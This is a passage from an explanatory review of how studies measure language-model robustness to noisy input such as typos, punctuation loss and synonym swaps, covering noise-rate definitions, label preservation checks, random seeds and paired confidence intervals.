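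The share is also an upper limit, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so an answer that would have changed on a second run of the same wording counts as an effect of phrasing. They also point out that a harsher set of changes would raise the share, so it is not a fixed property of a model.

### One rate, different amounts of noise

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much the definition of a noise rate can matter. The study tested four language models as judges of social bias. Each model read 3,822 short passages about two people and decided whether each passage leaned towards one of them or neither. One parameter, *p*, controlled five kinds of noise.

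For typos, *p* is the chance that the program tries to alter a word, and it skips words of fewer than three letters. For punctuation, *p* is the chance of removing each mark. From *p* = 0.3 upwards, it is also the chance of putting the whole text in lower case. One sentence from the study is "However, we do know that one of the employees was exhausted by noon." At *p* = 0.3, the two kinds of noise have quite different effects on it:

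- **Typos:** Nine of the 13 words are long enough, so the program alters 2.7 words on average, or 21%. One possible result is "However, we do knwo that one of the emplyees was exhaustef by noon."
- **Punctuation:** The sentence has two punctuation marks and one capital letter, so only "However," and "noon." can change. On average 0.8 words do, or 6%. The chance that nothing changes is 0.7³, or 34%.

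An attempted typo can fail too, for instance if the program swaps the two e's in "employees".

Ryu and colleagues measured how many words each type of noise actually altered across all the passages. At *p* = 0.3, punctuation noise altered 16% of the words, informal spelling 25%, typos 27%, and a combination of the three 47%. Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict on 10.7% of the passages with typos and 4.3% of those with punctuation noise. Typos therefore look 2.5 times as disruptive as punctuation noise at equal *p*, but only about 1.5 times as disruptive per altered word.

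The amount of noise also does not rise steadily with *p*. Punctuation noise altered 2.4% of words at *p* = 0.1 and 16.3% at *p* = 0.3, largely because the switch to lower case begins at the higher value.

Ryu and colleagues consider *p* ≈ 0.3 closest to real user text, mainly because about a quarter of the words in a sample of students' text messages had nonstandard spellings. Some of those spellings were presumably deliberate abbreviations, whereas their typo program puts accidental errors in the same share of words. In the Reddit posts and tweets used in the translation studies, between 2% and 7% of words were noisy.

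In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used MulTypo at typo rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, which they call low, moderate and severe. They describe 0.7 as a stress test rather than everyday typing. On that scale, a rate of 0.3 is closer to moderate than to low.

Neither team measured how often people mistype when they write to a language model. The retyped questions in NoiseQA have a word error rate of 7%, which is closest to the lowest of the three levels, so 0.3 is probably too high for ordinary typing errors.

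### Noise that changes the correct answer

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' short answers to science questions. They then altered the answers with typos, scanning errors, inserted words, paraphrases and synonyms. Synonyms reduced agreement with the original grades the most.

One student correctly answered "The motor will go on". The synonym program changed this to "The alarm will go off", and the model marked it wrong. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the model was right, but the test still counts its grade as an error because the stored grade is "correct".

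In another case, the program garbled an answer about the hardness of topaz. The model rejected it for naming quartz, a word that did not appear in the answer. The model was wrong about this, although the garbled text might not have deserved full credit anyway. Two cases are too few to show how much of the loss from synonyms reflects a weakness in the model.

Published rates of label preservation depend heavily on who judges and what they look for:

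| Study | Judge | Criterion | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran | Language model | Same meaning | 74% of word-level changes |
| Romanou and colleagues | Language model | Stored answer still holds | 99.8% for four kinds of word-level noise |
| Liu and colleagues | People | Meaning and key information both kept | 88.3%, 76.7% and 63.3% at typo rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 |

Romanou and colleagues use the criterion closest to the label preservation that a robustness test needs, but their figure of 99.8% is probably too high. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the language model in 94% of cases. Since the model rejected almost nothing, the experts must have rejected around 6%.

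The human ratings from Liu and colleagues are more worrying. Even at the lowest typo rate, raters judged that roughly one prompt in nine had lost something essential. The ratings cover only 45 prompts at each rate, so the uncertainty is about ten points either way.

Their imitation of learners' English did worse. It changes grammar and word choice to match the writer's supposed first language, and only 60% to 73% of the rewritten prompts kept their core content. On school mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 scored 96.8% with the original wording and 71.7% with wording modelled on Arabic speakers. Much of that drop may come from rewritten problems for which the stored answer was no longer correct, so it is not a reliable estimate of how much accuracy an Arabic-speaking user would lose.

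Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, used a weaker check. They compared word frequencies in the original and noisy question sets and found no significant difference. This comparison cannot detect a typo in a single number that determines the answer to a question.

A human check would be most informative on the items where the model's answer changed, with a similar number where it stayed the same for comparison. The checkers should try to answer each item from the noisy text alone, because if they compare it with the original, they may overlook how hard the noisy version is to understand.

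### What a report should contain

A report should give the actual noise rate and the loss for each type of noise. It should also include the results of a human check of meaning, results for several random seeds, and intervals computed over paired items.

Repeating a test with new seeds shows which results depend on the particular words the program happened to alter. In the study by Ryu and colleagues, typos at *p* = 0.3 made Llama-3.1-8B assign a leaning to 240 passages it had labelled neutral, while the reverse happened twice. The ratio of 120 to 1 therefore depends on just two cases. When they repeated the combined noise with four seeds, the number of new leanings stayed between 253 and 288, while the number of lost ones varied from zero to four. The ratio ranged from 68 to infinity, but new leanings outnumbered lost ones every time.

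A report should also say whether the program restarts from the same seed for each passage, which would put many errors at the same positions. The typo program may do this. At *p* = 0.1, it altered 11.5% of words rather than the expected 10%. Over 3,822 passages, that difference is unlikely to be chance if every passage gets fresh random numbers.

Using several seeds also shows which score differences are too small to interpret. Kodavali and Singh generated their noisy questions with three seeds, and scores on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU had average standard deviations of 0.47 to 1.01 points. A one-point difference between two models could therefore easily disappear with another seed.

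An interval should take account of the fact that the model answers the same questions with and without noise. Suppose that *b* of *n* answers change from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right. An approximate 95% interval for the loss is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Tran previews results on 1,172 science questions. Replacing words with similar ones, such as "of" with "off", lowered accuracy by 0.85 points on average and changed about fifty answers per model. If 30 of those became wrong and 20 became right, the loss is 0.85 points, give or take 1.2, so it could be zero. Treating the clean and noisy scores as independent would widen the margin to about four points for a model with an accuracy near 50%. A report should therefore also give *b* and *c*, the numbers of answers that changed in each direction.

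Romanou and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling the six benchmarks, so the intervals show how much the loss depends on the choice of benchmarks. They don't show how precisely the loss on any one benchmark is known.

Even paired intervals are too narrow if the items are near-copies. The 3,822 passages in the bias study come from 42 questions, each repeated with 91 pairs of names. Ryu and colleagues therefore also counted the results by question. For Llama under combined noise, new leanings outnumbered lost ones on 41 of the 42 questions, so a few unusual questions cannot explain the result.

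Averages over noise types can hide large differences. In *LANTERN*, Phi-3.5-mini's MMLU score fell by 10.6 points when half of the words had typos, 8.9 when they had missing letters and 5.1 when they had doubled letters. The losses from separate types of noise also don't always add up when the types occur together. Liu and colleagues found that learner-style English and typos had roughly additive effects on mathematics problems. On MMLU, however, Llama-3-8B lost about 11 points less from the combination than the sum of the two separate losses.

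The clean score needs checking as well, because every drop in score is measured from it. Gemma 2 2B scored 7.35% on clean questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 22.17% when a tenth of the words had typos. Kodavali and Singh describe the model as robust on this test. However, the questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The clean run probably went wrong, perhaps because the scoring program could not read the model's answers. A tester who sees noise raise a score this much should rerun the clean test before calling the model robust.
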